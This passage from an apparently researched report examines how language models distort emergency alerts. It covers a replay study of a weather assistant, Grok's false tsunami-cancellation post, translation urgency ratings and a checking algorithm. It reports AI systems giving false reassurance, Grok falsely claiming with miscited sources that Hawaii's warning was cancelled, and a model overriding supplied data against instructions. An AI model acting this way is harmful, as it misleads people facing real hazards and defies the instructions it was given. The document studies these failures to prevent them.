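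The 2:43 PM bulletin shows why a coder may need to score certainty more than once. The tsunami was certain by then, but the bulletin warned only that it "could cause damage" along the coasts. An alert announcing a "confirmed destructive tsunami" would present the damage as certain too.

An alert can also turn a bulletin's advice into an order. Changing "prepare to leave" to "leave now" raises the urgency, but changing a recommended evacuation to a mandatory one may keep the same timing while adding an order that no official has given. No CAP scale measures the change from advice to order, so the coder should label the order as an invented detail.

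### Fadurudeen's replay of real alerts

The most detailed evidence on false reassurance began with an error during Fadurudeen's testing of Stormwise, an assistant that advises people on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a comparison version given only the season and current conditions produced an answer saying there were no active alerts, although the Weather Service had issued two.

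To find out how common such answers are, Fadurudeen ran a program that checked 67 cities every 10 minutes for four days in October 2026 and saved their official alerts. This produced 117 cases that could be replayed exactly: 69 with an active alert, 32 in US cities with no alert, and 16 in cities outside the United States, which the Weather Service doesn't cover.

Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions of the assistant, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first, the production version, received the alerts and Stormwise's normal instructions. The second received the alerts and neutral instructions. The third, a "blind" version, received the neutral instructions but no alerts. The fourth was also blind, and its neutral instructions also required it to disclose that it couldn't access live alerts and to refer users to official sources. These four versions had to return a severity level,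 from none to extreme, along with their advice. The fifth received only a question about how to prepare in a given city.

| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any concern on quiet days | Moderate or higher concern on quiet days | Same severity as the official alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, with alerts | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Neutral, with alerts | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% | 3.1% | 53.0% |
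| Blind | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| Blind, told to disclose | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% | 46.9% | 23.9% |

The fifth version isn't in the table because it gave no guidance in any of the 69 alert cases. It asked what the user was preparing for.

Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this sample. Without them, the model guessed from the weather at that moment, which can be pleasant hours before a flood. It described conditions as calm or told the user that there was no immediate threat, but it never flatly denied that an alert existed. An automated keyword check therefore missed 53 of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading the answers.

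Telling the blind model to disclose its limits didn't help. It disclosed them in only 12 of the 69 alert cases and still described a calm situation in 31. The false reassurance rate was 44.9%, up from 37.7% without the instruction, but chance could easily produce a difference that size. An earlier pilot with 16 cases had found no false reassurance with this instruction, so an office that relied on the pilot would have adopted a fix that doesn't work.

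### Alarm on quiet days

The neutral version with alerts raised some concern on 28 of the 32 quiet days, with 27 rated "minor" and one "moderate". CAP's definition of Minor includes cases with no known threat, so many of these ratings are closer to poor labeling than to false alarms. The blind version was much worse, with 16 minor and 15 moderate ratings. Nearly half of its quiet days score +2 on the escalation scale.

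This problem could arise in a system that writes a daily message for every county, whether or not anything is happening. Having to produce a message on a quiet day would make the model somewhat more likely to include something as worth mentioning. An office that rewrites bulletins wouldn't normally have this problem, because on a quiet day there is no bulletin to rewrite.

One sentence in the production instructions tells the model that on quiet days, when there are no active alerts, it should say so plainly and briefly and not invent urgency. Fadurudeen wrote down a prediction about this sentence before testing it in two ways. Adding it to the neutral version cut the share of quiet days with any concern from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the production version raised the share only from 0% to 3.1%, or one case in 32. The sentence helps by itself, but something else in the production version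 has much the same effect, and Fadurudeen hasn't identified it.

The most relevant figure for rewriting is probably the 53.0% match on severity. The neutral version received each alert's official severity but assigned a different level almost half the time. However, it was supposed to judge the severity for someone preparing at home and had no instruction to copy the official value. Fadurudeen doesn't report how many of the mismatches were too high, so the figure doesn't give a rate of escalation. The production version matched 86.7% of the time with the same data and model, which suggests that instructions strongly affect whether a model keeps the official level.

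### How far the study reaches

Fadurudeen tested a model's advice, not its ability to restate a bulletin, and gave it only the headline-level fields of each alert. A full bulletin might help a model keep the right alert level, or it might give the model more alarming phrases to repeat.

The hazards were also fairly mild. No alert in the final set had Extreme severity, and almost none were for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or wildfire. The computer that collected the data was in sleep mode for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, which leave the least time to catch an error.

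An earlier version of the data included a group of ten tsunami warnings, all of which turned out to be test messages. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's answers described the alert as a test. He then removed every message whose CAP status wasn't Actual, but the production software had no such filter. Without one, a rewriting system could escalate a routine test into a real tsunami warning.

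The zeros depend partly on definitions. Fadurudeen, who built Stormwise, was the only person to label the answers. In a first pass, Fadurudeen labeled six of the production version's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote more detailed categories, under which none of the six counted because each had named the hazard. The final labels still include three production answers that downplayed the alert and four that addressed the wrong hazard. Counting downplaying as false reassurance would raise the production version's rate from zero to 4.5%. The gap between the blind versions and the others would be large under either definition.

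The production system returned no answer in three of the 69 alert cases. It limited each answer to 500 tokens, and repeat runs of the failed cases used almost all of them, so the most likely explanation is that the original answers reached the limit. These cases don't count as false reassurance, but the users would have received nothing while an alert was active.

### Grok's false cancellation

On the afternoon of the Russian earthquake, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, explicitly denied an active warning, which none of Fadurudeen's replayed answers did. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a syndicated SFGATE report, Grok posted that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 PM because data showed no significant waves. "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe," Grok added.

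The official record shows that this was false. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued the warning in message 3 at 2:43 PM and continued it in message 4 at 3:51 PM, so no message in between could have cancelled it. The warning stayed in force until 10:38 PM, when the Center lowered it to an advisory. It was true that no impacts had occurred by 3:23 PM, but only because the first wave was almost four hours away. That evening a gauge at Kahului, on Maui, recorded water 5.7 feet above normal sea level.

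Four minutes after the false post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska, so it had access to the correct information in some form. Nobody has published an explanation of the error. The false post miscited sources and gave an exact time, which would make readers less likely to doubt it. A person on the coast who saw only that post could have gone home hours before the waves arrived. The Star reported that the danger passed without major damage and did not name anyone who had acted on the post.

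The same article reported complaints about Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. One critic added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear and called it "dangerously wrong". This complaint is much weaker evidence than the Grok post because the summary's wording isn't available to compare with the bulletins. Google replied that Search updates automatically and was by then showing a dedicated tsunami alert feature.

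An agency that uses a model to write updates would face a similar risk, although neither company was rewriting a bulletin for an agency. A false cancellation is worse than most other errors because it tells people to stop protecting themselves, while people who are given the wrong wind speed still know there is a storm. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) recommends that authorities announce the "all clear" as deliberately as the original warning, in a consistent and digitally signed form. People who knew what a real cancellation looks like might have been slower to believe Grok.

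### Urgency in translation

A translated warning should seem as urgent as the original. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested whether a language model would rate the same emergency equally urgent in different languages. They used ChatGPT to write 100 short disaster scenarios and a small translation model to translate them into 29 other languages. They then had Llama 3.2, a very small model from Meta, rate the urgency of each version on a six-level scale from Not Urgent to Critical.

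One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area and the need to deploy evacuation and repair teams instantly.

| Language | Llama's rating |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Latin American Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not Urgent |

Translation could also raise the ratings. When Llama rated a scenario Medium in English, it raised the rating to High in 51.5% of translations and kept it at Medium in the rest. It sometimes lowered scenarios it had rated Critical in English to Low or Not Urgent. These comparisons cover only the 14 languages in which Llama gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios. In the other languages, it often refused or gave an answer that wasn't on the scale.

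People's ratings were more consistent across languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, and gave each person half the scenarios in English and half in their own language. When the ratings of a scenario differed, they usually differed by one level. For example, two-thirds of the scenarios rated Very Low in English were rated Low in translation. A different person rated each version, so some of those differences may come from the raters rather than the language.

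Some of the translations probably lost the urgency of the original. The Marathi version of a scenario about strong winds leaves out a request for help with trimming trees and securing loose objects. But the Marathi version of the gas leak still describes a large leak and an urgent need for teams, and Llama rated it Low anyway, so there the problem seems to be that the model reads Marathi badly. Marathi and Amharic aren't among the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports. The instructions were in the same language as the scenario, so the study can't separate the effect of translating the emergency from the effect of translating the prompt.

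A larger current model would very likely do better. The scenarios were also invented, and the model rated messages rather than writing them. The results are most useful as a warning about automatic checks. If an agency used a small, cheap model like this one to check that its Amharic alert was as urgent as the English one, the model could pass a translation that had lost its urgency or reject one that had kept it.

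Even in English, the ratings were not always sensible. Llama rated a scenario High in which strong winds "could cause minor damage to property".

### The hurricane graphic

People who write warnings sometimes want a stronger message than the forecast supports. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic, which they had made with a chatbot, of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" to the Alabama coast. A sting jet is a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends inside some storms.

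Bittle got the story from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard about it from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager wanted local stakeholders to focus on the county's risk. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," she said.

The account is second-hand and omits what was wrong with the graphic and which forecast the manager started from, so the graphic can't be scored for escalation. If no official forecast mentioned a sting jet, the graphic contained an invented hazard. Otherwise, the chatbot may have put the sting jet in the wrong place or made it look too certain.

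The manager wanted people to pay attention, and the chatbot wrote a message that would get their attention. A model asked to "make people take this seriously" can easily do so by exaggerating the danger. The person who asked is also less likely to notice the exaggeration, because the message looks like what they wanted.

### Strong warnings and lost trust

Many official alerts are incomplete or full of jargon, so warning researchers have good reason to want clearer and more forceful messages. By this reasoning, a model that turns a weakly worded bulletin into a direct instruction is fixing the most common failure in public warnings, and a slightly strong adjective is a minor concern.

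The opposing worry is that exaggeration reduces trust. If people shelter from "destructive" storms that only break a few branches, they may not shelter from the next one. AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views during the July 2025 tsunami warnings, and Beaty similarly argues that people who know such fakes exist may hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. This is plausible, but the argument concerns fake videos rather than exaggerated alerts, and Beaty's opinion article doesn't measure how many people hesitated.

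Evidence on whether false alarms affect how people respond to later warnings is mixed. Fadurudeen summarizes two studies of tornado warnings in the United States. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people define false alarms in widely different ways. The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms didn't predict how many false alarms residents thought they had experienced, but it did predict how they responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

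These findings don't necessarily conflict. False alarms could affect behavior even if people don't keep count of them, and the effect could still be smaller than forecasters fear. But neither study is about rewritten alerts. In tornado research, a false alarm is usually a warning that a forecaster issued in good faith for a tornado that didn't appear. An escalated alert contains a claim that the forecaster never made, though the agency still gets blamed for it.

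Suppose an office issues 100 flood bulletins over several years, each giving a 30% chance of flooding, and its forecasts are accurate. About 30 floods will happen. Under CAP, the certainty of each bulletin would be Possible. If a model writes "flooding is likely" every time, readers who take "likely" to mean more than 50% will expect more than 50 floods. When they see about 30, they may conclude that the office exaggerates, even though its forecasts were accurate.

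Forecasters already allow for the risks of missed and unnecessary warnings when they choose between a watch and a warning, or between one level and the next. It is reasonable for them to lean toward caution, since a missed warning can kill and an unnecessary one usually keeps people indoors for an hour. Some people would prefer a model that leans toward caution for the same reason, but this would add a second safety margin to the forecasters' own, and nobody has decided how large it should be.

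### Raising urgency without raising severity

The dispute partly comes from two meanings of "urgent". CAP uses urgency to mean how much time is left, while in everyday use an urgent message is one that makes people act promptly. A writer can usually make a message more urgent in the everyday sense without changing its CAP urgency.

The mock train derailment alert from Snair and colleagues, with its unexplained "ERZ" and "SIP", is a good test. It confirms that ammonia is escaping, orders people to shelter immediately and forbids them to evacuate, so it already has the highest urgency and certainty that CAP allows. A plainer version could read:

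> Ammonia gas is leaking from a derailed train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now. Do not try to evacuate.

This is much more likely to get people indoors, and it scores zero on severity, urgency and certainty. "A deadly gas cloud is spreading toward homes" would also get attention, but it adds claims about the gas's effects and direction that are not in the original.

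The original defines the zone as sectors 7A and 7B, which lie "generally" north of one road and west of the other. The plainer version leaves out the sectors, so it could apply to everyone for a hundred miles to the northwest, and its area score is +1. To make the alert both clear and faithful, the writer needs a map of the sectors or a list of the neighborhoods in them, rather than more forceful wording.

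When a hazard is less immediate, a deadline is better than "now". Suppose a bulletin describes flooding as possible along a creek on Thursday, and the agency's approved advice is to move vehicles in advance. "Act now! Flooding is coming" overstates both the certainty and the urgency. "Flooding is possible along the creek Thursday. Move your car to higher ground by Wednesday night" preserves both and gives people a specific action and a deadline.

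Readers may infer more danger from a direct sentence than from a hesitant one, even if both contain the same facts. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same warning, one in the bulletin's cautious wording and the other as short instructions with a deadline. Researchers would ask each group what they would do and when, and how severe and likely they thought the event was. If the second group planned to act sooner but gave the same answers about severity and likelihood, offices could use direct wording freely. If the second group also rated the danger higher, offices would need to state the official level in plain words, such as "minor flooding", next to the instruction.

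## Why models depart from the source

Invented end times, swapped wind speeds and exaggerated dangers share several causes. Some of these causes are supported by experiments in which researchers changed one thing, such as the reply format, and measured the effect. Others are inferred from how models work or from related data, and one is a conjecture. None of the experiments had models rewrite official bulletins, so even a well-supported cause may matter more or less in alerts than in the experiments.

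| Cause | Example of the resulting error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A format that demands missing content | An invented end time | Shown by experiment on other tasks |
| Typical warnings in the training text | The usual hail size, added to a wind-only warning | Inferred |
| A prompt that asks for urgency | "Grave danger" for a moderate risk | Shown for an extreme prompt, inferred for ordinary ones |
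| A character limit | A lost "possible" | Inferred |
| High sampling temperature | An occasional wrong digit | Inferred |
| Long instructions | Missing details of the event | Conjectured |
| Input that looks wrong | A record river level changed to a normal one | Tested by experiment, which found a very small effect |

### Formats that demand missing content

If an alert template includes "until ___" and the bulletin gives no end time, the model has to leave a gap, ask for the time or make one up. *PhantomFill* (2026) suggests that the reply format strongly affects which of these happens. The study gave models inputs that didn't contain the answer to the question and changed only the reply format: free prose, a structured form with an option for having no answer, or a structured form with required fields and no such option.

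When a form had a required field for sentiment, one model made up an answer in all 40 trials. The nine open models made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. When the form had required fields, an instruction meant to prevent this had no effect on four of the six models tested with it.

According to *PhantomFill*, the most dangerous field is one with a fixed list of answers that doesn't include "unknown". CAP avoids this problem because its urgency, severity and certainty scales all include Unknown. But the gateway to the phone carriers doesn't accept Unknown, so a vendor might leave it out of the form for phone alerts. A model using that form for a flood of unknown severity could choose only Severe or Extreme.

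A model may report a hazard even when it has the option to report none. Fadurudeen's weather assistant could return a severity of "none", but the neutral version with alerts rarely did so on quiet days. The form also required a primary concern and a list of steps, which may have pushed the model to report a problem, though a one-sentence instruction removed much of the effect.

Models also fill gaps in their source material when they write ordinary prose. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, models answered questions that their reference material covered only in part. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Claude's rate varied from 40% on family rights to 97% on job automation. Adding the instruction, a single sentence, cut the overall rates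 to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama then also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

The two studies are compatible if telling a model to leave gaps works only when the format allows them. The errors that remained in the pilot were claims stated more strongly than the material supported. An instruction that stops a model from inventing an alert's end time may therefore not stop it from changing "possible" to "likely".

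Sometimes a whole document is missing from the input. *Beyond Facts* (2025) left out part of the input and found that models often proceeded as if it were there and changed the task to one they could complete. Some invented a missing article, in certain cases labeling it hypothetical. In alert software, a failed download could leave a model with instructions but no bulletin, and the model could then write a fluent warning about a storm that nobody had forecast.

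### The pull of typical warnings

A model's training makes some phrases likely before it is given the bulletin. "60 mph wind gusts and quarter size hail" is a common phrase in US storm warnings, so a model might include hail in an alert when the bulletin mentions only wind.

Researchers can measure how familiar a text is to a model with a score called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

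Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 7 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

For *CrisiText*, Gonella and colleagues calculated Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on official US safety advice. It was lowest for tornadoes (6.7), followed by attacks (8.3) and winter weather (9.1), so the tornado advice was the most familiar to the model. They then trained models on two of these hazards and tested them on the third, with and without the official advice. An AI judge preferred the instructions written with the advice in 74% of attack cases, 71% of winter weather cases and 63% of tornado cases, so the advice helped least where it was already most familiar.

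This supports the view that a model can produce standard advice from memory. It doesn't show that models replace a bulletin's details with remembered ones, so their tendency to favour usual values is still an inference. Some earlier cases fit it, including CrimeRadar's stock sentence about the firefighter's undisclosed condition and the ages that models added to patients' stories.

### Prompts that ask for urgency

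*CrisiText* also shows how a prompt can escalate a warning. Gonella and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a good message for each event, with instructions to avoid alarming terms, and then deliberately bad ones for comparison. One archived alert described saturated ground in western Washington and an elevated risk of landslides. The good message said that heavy rain had saturated the ground, while the message with a deliberately bad tone said that the region was "in grave danger".

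The same model wrote both messages about the same event, so the instructions caused the difference. This is an extreme case because the team wanted bad examples. A milder request, such as "write an engaging post", seems likely to cause some escalation, but how often it would have the same effect is unknown.

Preparing the data could also add danger to the warnings. Before writing any warnings, GPT-4o-mini turned the archived alerts into lists of events, with the instruction to "indicate danger when unspecified". If the model followed this literally, it could list a danger that the original alert didn't mention. A warning written from that list would match the list but not the official alert. The same could happen in any office where one model tidies up a bulletin before another writes from it, so a coder needs to compare the finished alert with the original bulletin.

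### Character limits

Qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them. Shortening "Flooding possible along the creek Thursday" to "Flooding along the creek Thursday" saves nine characters but turns a possibility into a forecast. Removing "northern" from "northern Carr County" saves another nine but extends the warning to the whole county. Cutting a verb or the name of the hazard would leave a broken sentence, so a model shortening a message is more likely to drop the qualifiers.

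The idea that shorter character limits make models drop more qualifiers is an inference from how sentences work. To test it, researchers could give a model the same bulletins with several character limits and count the qualifiers lost at each one. The nearest evidence is that officials' 90-character messages omitted more than their 360-character ones, and that simplified Italian translations had more errors than ordinary ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length on a model.

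The character limit may not be the only reason models write short messages. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella and colleagues asked Llama to be short and use at most 300 characters. Before any extra training, and without safety guidelines in the prompt, its warnings averaged 173 characters. A model that writes so far below the limit could drop a qualifier that would have fit, and raising the limit might not restore it.

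### Sampling temperature

A model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice favors the highest score. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two wind speeds, and the correct one, "60", scores 4 points higher than "70". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "70" about once in 56 attempts. At 0.2, it does so less than once in 400 million. But if "70" has the higher score, perhaps because the model has confused two gust speeds, a low temperature makes it write the wrong number almost every time.

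Lower temperature should therefore reduce random errors without correcting systematic ones. The reduction in random errors is an inference, because no study has counted changed facts in alerts at different temperatures. The native speakers who judged the *CrisiLangs* warnings preferred the lowest setting, but they were judging grammar and compliance with the task. There is better evidence that a low temperature isn't enough. Fadurudeen ran every test at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, and still found false reassurance and unnecessary concern. The outputs weren't fully repeatable even then, since requests that had failed succeeded when run again with the same settings.

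### Long instructions

An office might give a model several pages of safety guidance along with a ten-line bulletin. In *CrisiLangs*, most annotators preferred the model without guidelines, and Gonella and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A long block of instructions may dilute the model's attention to the details of the event, or training may have already taught the model most of what the guidelines contain.

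Some of the *CrisiText* results suggest that official guidance does not distract models from the event. Gonella and colleagues tested models on hazards left out of their training and scored the description of the threat separately from the advice. Adding the guidance barely changed the description's word overlap with the reference message, which went from 0.510 to 0.508 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advice improved slightly, from 0.249 to 0.269. If the guidance had distracted the models, the description should have become noticeably worse. However, word overlap would hardly change if "60 mph" became "70 mph", so these scores can't rule out distraction that causes factual errors of this kind, which matter most.

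### Input that looks wrong

Suppose a bulletin forecasts a crest of 41 feet on a river that has never risen above 29. A model could treat 41 as a typing error and write 31, or add that the figure is unlikely. People most need the forecast number in record-breaking events, because their own experience is least useful then.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models copy facts less faithfully when the facts conflict with what they learned in training. The researchers took 1,023 sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, based on Wikipedia. They then made 912 counterfactual sets by swapping in other real names, places, dates and numbers, and 912 fictional sets by swapping in made-up ones. Nine open-weight models turned each set into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with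 about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5.

| Models | Factual input | Fictional input | Counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual inputs lowered scores by only 0.049 points overall, and even that may be too high an estimate. On a sample also scored by human annotators, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual inputs and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The 0.19-point gap between these two figures is larger than the overall drop. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as a second judge, the drop was 0.177, but its scores agreed much less well with the human scores.

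The team also asked the models to classify each input as factual, fictional or counterfactual, because a false fact can cause a conflict only if the model recognizes it as false. Small models did little better than chance. Their outputs scored an average of 3.88 for inputs they called factual and 3.44 for those they called counterfactual. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the models rather than from disbelief, because the most faithful small model called 94% of its inputs factual. Large models were better at recognizing the false inputs, and their scores hardly changed.

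A small drop in the average score can hide a few serious errors. If one output in about 80 fell from a perfect 5 to a 1 and nothing else changed, the average would drop by 0.049. Llama 4 Scout made such errors in the experiment. It was told to use only the input and preserve every value, but when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it restored the true year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of a Czech singer's album because the singer hadn't been born yet. Explicitly telling the models to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference to the average scores.

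For weather, the result is encouraging but indirect. A model may be less likely to change a flood forecast than the date of a battle, because it can memorize the battle's true date but not the true value for a future flood. On the other hand, a crest of 41 feet looks more like a typo than a seventeenth-century battle dated 2013 does, which may make a model more likely to correct it. The models also ran with reasoning off or set low. A model that reasons at length might notice more oddities, and either correct them or follow the bulletin.

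### Error rates on supplied documents

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, maintains a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document. Its current test, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary under 20% of the original length. An automatic detector gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and the published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

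| Model | Summaries flagged at launch |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 | More than 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

These figures are a year old and the developers have since released stronger models, so the figures are best read as a recent baseline for difficult documents, not as the rates for models on sale in December 2026. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara staff co-wrote, similarly found that models given a source still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source.

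A different kind of test asks questions without supplying a document. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that Joe Biden became US president in 2020, though he was inaugurated in January 2021. This is an error of recall. A model can do badly on such questions and still copy "6:45 PM" correctly from a source, or recall the height of every river gauge and still mix up two forecasts. Results from both kinds of test are often called a "hallucination rate", so an office comparing products should check whether the model was given the source during testing.

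Neither rate predicts how often an alert will contain an error. Recall tests don't include the bulletin. Vectara's articles come from fields such as law, medicine and sports, with no category for weather or emergencies. Its rate is the share of summaries flagged, not the share of claims, and a summary of a long article has many more chances to contain an error than a 360-character alert. The prompt also bans outside knowledge, so adding standard safety advice would violate it even though an agency would permit that advice. A summary that left out the end time could still pass.

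Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles and for complex text. Bulletins are usually short, which should help, but they can also be dense with codes and abbreviations, which may make errors more likely.

### What stronger models change

Larger models copy supplied facts more reliably. In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, average faithfulness rose from 3.49 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 4.96 for gpt-oss-120b. The improvement was greatest in Upper Sorbian, where small models averaged 1.43 and large ones 4.85. An office that rejected a small model because of its errors in a minority language may get much better results from a large one.

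However, gpt-oss-120b also had a rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. The two scores measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the same model can be almost perfect with a handful of facts and much less reliable with a long document. More capable models don't always do better on the leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro was strong at reasoning, yet it had four times the rate of the smaller, older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

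The measured rate of unsupported information also depends on which model judges the outputs. In the Czech and Slovak experiment, Kimi flagged it in less than 1% of the large models' outputs, while DeepSeek flagged it in 3% to 11% of the same outputs, depending on how the models had classified the input.

Some errors start with what the model is given, and a stronger model can't always prevent them. If the bulletin has no end time, the model can't copy one from it. At best, a stronger model can leave the field blank more reliably, but not if the field is required. A stronger model may also follow a bad instruction more effectively. If an official asks for a message that will frighten people into leaving, a model that writes well will probably exaggerate more convincingly than one that writes badly.

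## Checking one alert against its bulletin

Ordinary code can compare the wind speeds, end times and map areas in a draft alert with those in its bulletin before anyone sends it. Deciding whether the bulletin supports a sentence like "winds have downed power lines" is harder, and usually takes a language model or a smaller model trained for the task. Researchers have tested such models on news summaries, answers to questions and clinical notes, but not on weather bulletins, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to alerts.

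### The checking algorithm

The software first confirms that the bulletin is in force, that its CAP status is Actual, and that no update or cancellation has replaced it. It then takes these steps:

1. Extract the hazard, values, units, places, times and certainty from both texts. Record what each number describes, so that a gust of 60 mph can't match a temperature of 60°F.
2. Normalize the results. Convert times to universal time, number words to digits, "quarter-size" to 1 inch, and words such as "possible" or "hitting" to a CAP certainty level.
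3. Compare the two records field by field, allowing for the agency's own rounding.
4. Test every remaining statement for entailment: if the bulletin is true, must the statement be true? If not, look for the statement in the approved advice.
5. Go through the essential facts for this type of bulletin and list any that the alert leaves out.
6. Block the alert if it contradicts the bulletin on the hazard, area, time or a value. Flag it for a person if it overstates the certainty, makes an unsupported statement, lacks an essential fact or contains something the software couldn't read. Otherwise, pass it.

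A mistake in the extraction step can prevent all the later steps from detecting an error. If the software doesn't recognize "eighty-mile-an-hour winds" as a gust speed, it won't compare that figure with the bulletin's 60 mph. One safeguard is to have the software check that every number and place name in the alert was extracted, and send any that weren't to a person.

The software should complete every step even after it finds a reason to block the alert. Otherwise, the operator will correct one error, resubmit the draft and only then learn about the next.

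### The Carr County alert, step by step

The bad Carr County alert reads: "Dangerous storm hitting Carr County. 80 mph winds have downed power lines in Milton. Shelter indoors now until 7:45 PM." The algorithm gives these results:

| Check | Alert | Bulletin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Dangerous storm | Severe thunderstorm | Pass |
| Wind | 80 mph | 60 mph | Block |
| End time | 7:45 PM | 6:45 PM | Block |
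| Area | Carr County | Northern Carr County | Block |
| Certainty | "Hitting" (Observed) | "Radar indicated" (Likely) | Flag |
| Entailment | Power lines are down in Milton | Nothing about power lines | Flag |
| Entailment | Shelter indoors now | Nothing, but the approved advice includes it | Pass |
| Missing facts | None of these | Storm movement, hail size, expected damage | Flag |

A crude text search would miss the area error, because the words "Carr County" appear in the bulletin. The software needs a map to detect that the alert covers too large an area.

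The downed power lines best show why the entailment step is needed. If the operator corrected only the wind speed, area and end time, the alert would claim that 60 mph winds have downed power lines in Milton. Every number, place and time would match the bulletin, but the damage would still be invented.

### Checking places on the map

To check a place, the software looks up its map position in a gazetteer, a list of place names and their positions, and tests whether that position is inside the warning polygon.

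The lookup can fail because many places share a name. A national gazetteer lists a Milton in Massachusetts, another in Florida and several more. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) tested ways of matching place names in text to map locations. One system, built on a Gemma model, had an accuracy of 0.90 on one dataset and 0.56 on another. The paper suggests that duplicated names, such as European names reused in the United States, contributed to the errors. Place names in alerts should be easier to match because the bulletin gives the state and counties. If the software searches only the warned counties and their neighbors, few duplicates remain. A name that isn't in the gazetteer, such as "Whata Bod", should go to a person.

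For the polygon test, the software draws an imaginary line due east from the place and counts how many sides of the polygon it crosses. If the count is odd, the place is inside. If it is even, the place is outside. A line from the point $(x, y)$ crosses the side between $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ if exactly one end of that side is north of $y$ and

$$x < x_1 + \frac{(y - y_1)(x_2 - x_1)}{y_2 - y_1}$$

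Suppose Carr County is a rectangle 30 miles wide and 24 miles tall, with positions measured in miles east and north of its southwest corner. The warning polygon has corners at (0, 12), (0, 22), (30, 24) and (30, 10). Milton is at (10, 18). A line east from Milton crosses only the polygon's eastern side, so Milton is inside. Fenton, another fictional town, is at (20, 5). A line east from there crosses no sides, so Fenton is outside. A line east from a town 5 miles west of the county, at (−5, 18), crosses two sides, so the town is also outside.

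Counties need a different test because they are areas, not points. The polygon covers 360 of Carr County's 720 square miles, or 50%, so an alert that names the whole county is wrong. Polygons rarely follow county lines exactly, so an office might accept a county name if the polygon covers at least 95% of the county. Large towns need a similar rule, since a polygon can cover only part of one.

The software should also check for warned counties that the alert doesn't mention. It should test only the places that the alert describes as being in danger. "A storm 10 miles west of Milton" may correctly give a position outside the polygon, because the warning covers where the storm is going.

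A language model is a poor choice for the geometry. *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) gave models the coordinates of two shapes and asked for the relation between them, such as "within" or "disjoint". The paper notes that the answer may look obvious to a person but takes several steps of reasoning. Ordinary code runs those steps almost instantly and gives the same answer every time. The most likely error in the code is swapped coordinates, because CAP puts latitude first and the format in that study puts longitude first. A program that confuses the two will place every town outside the polygon.

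### Checking without the bulletin

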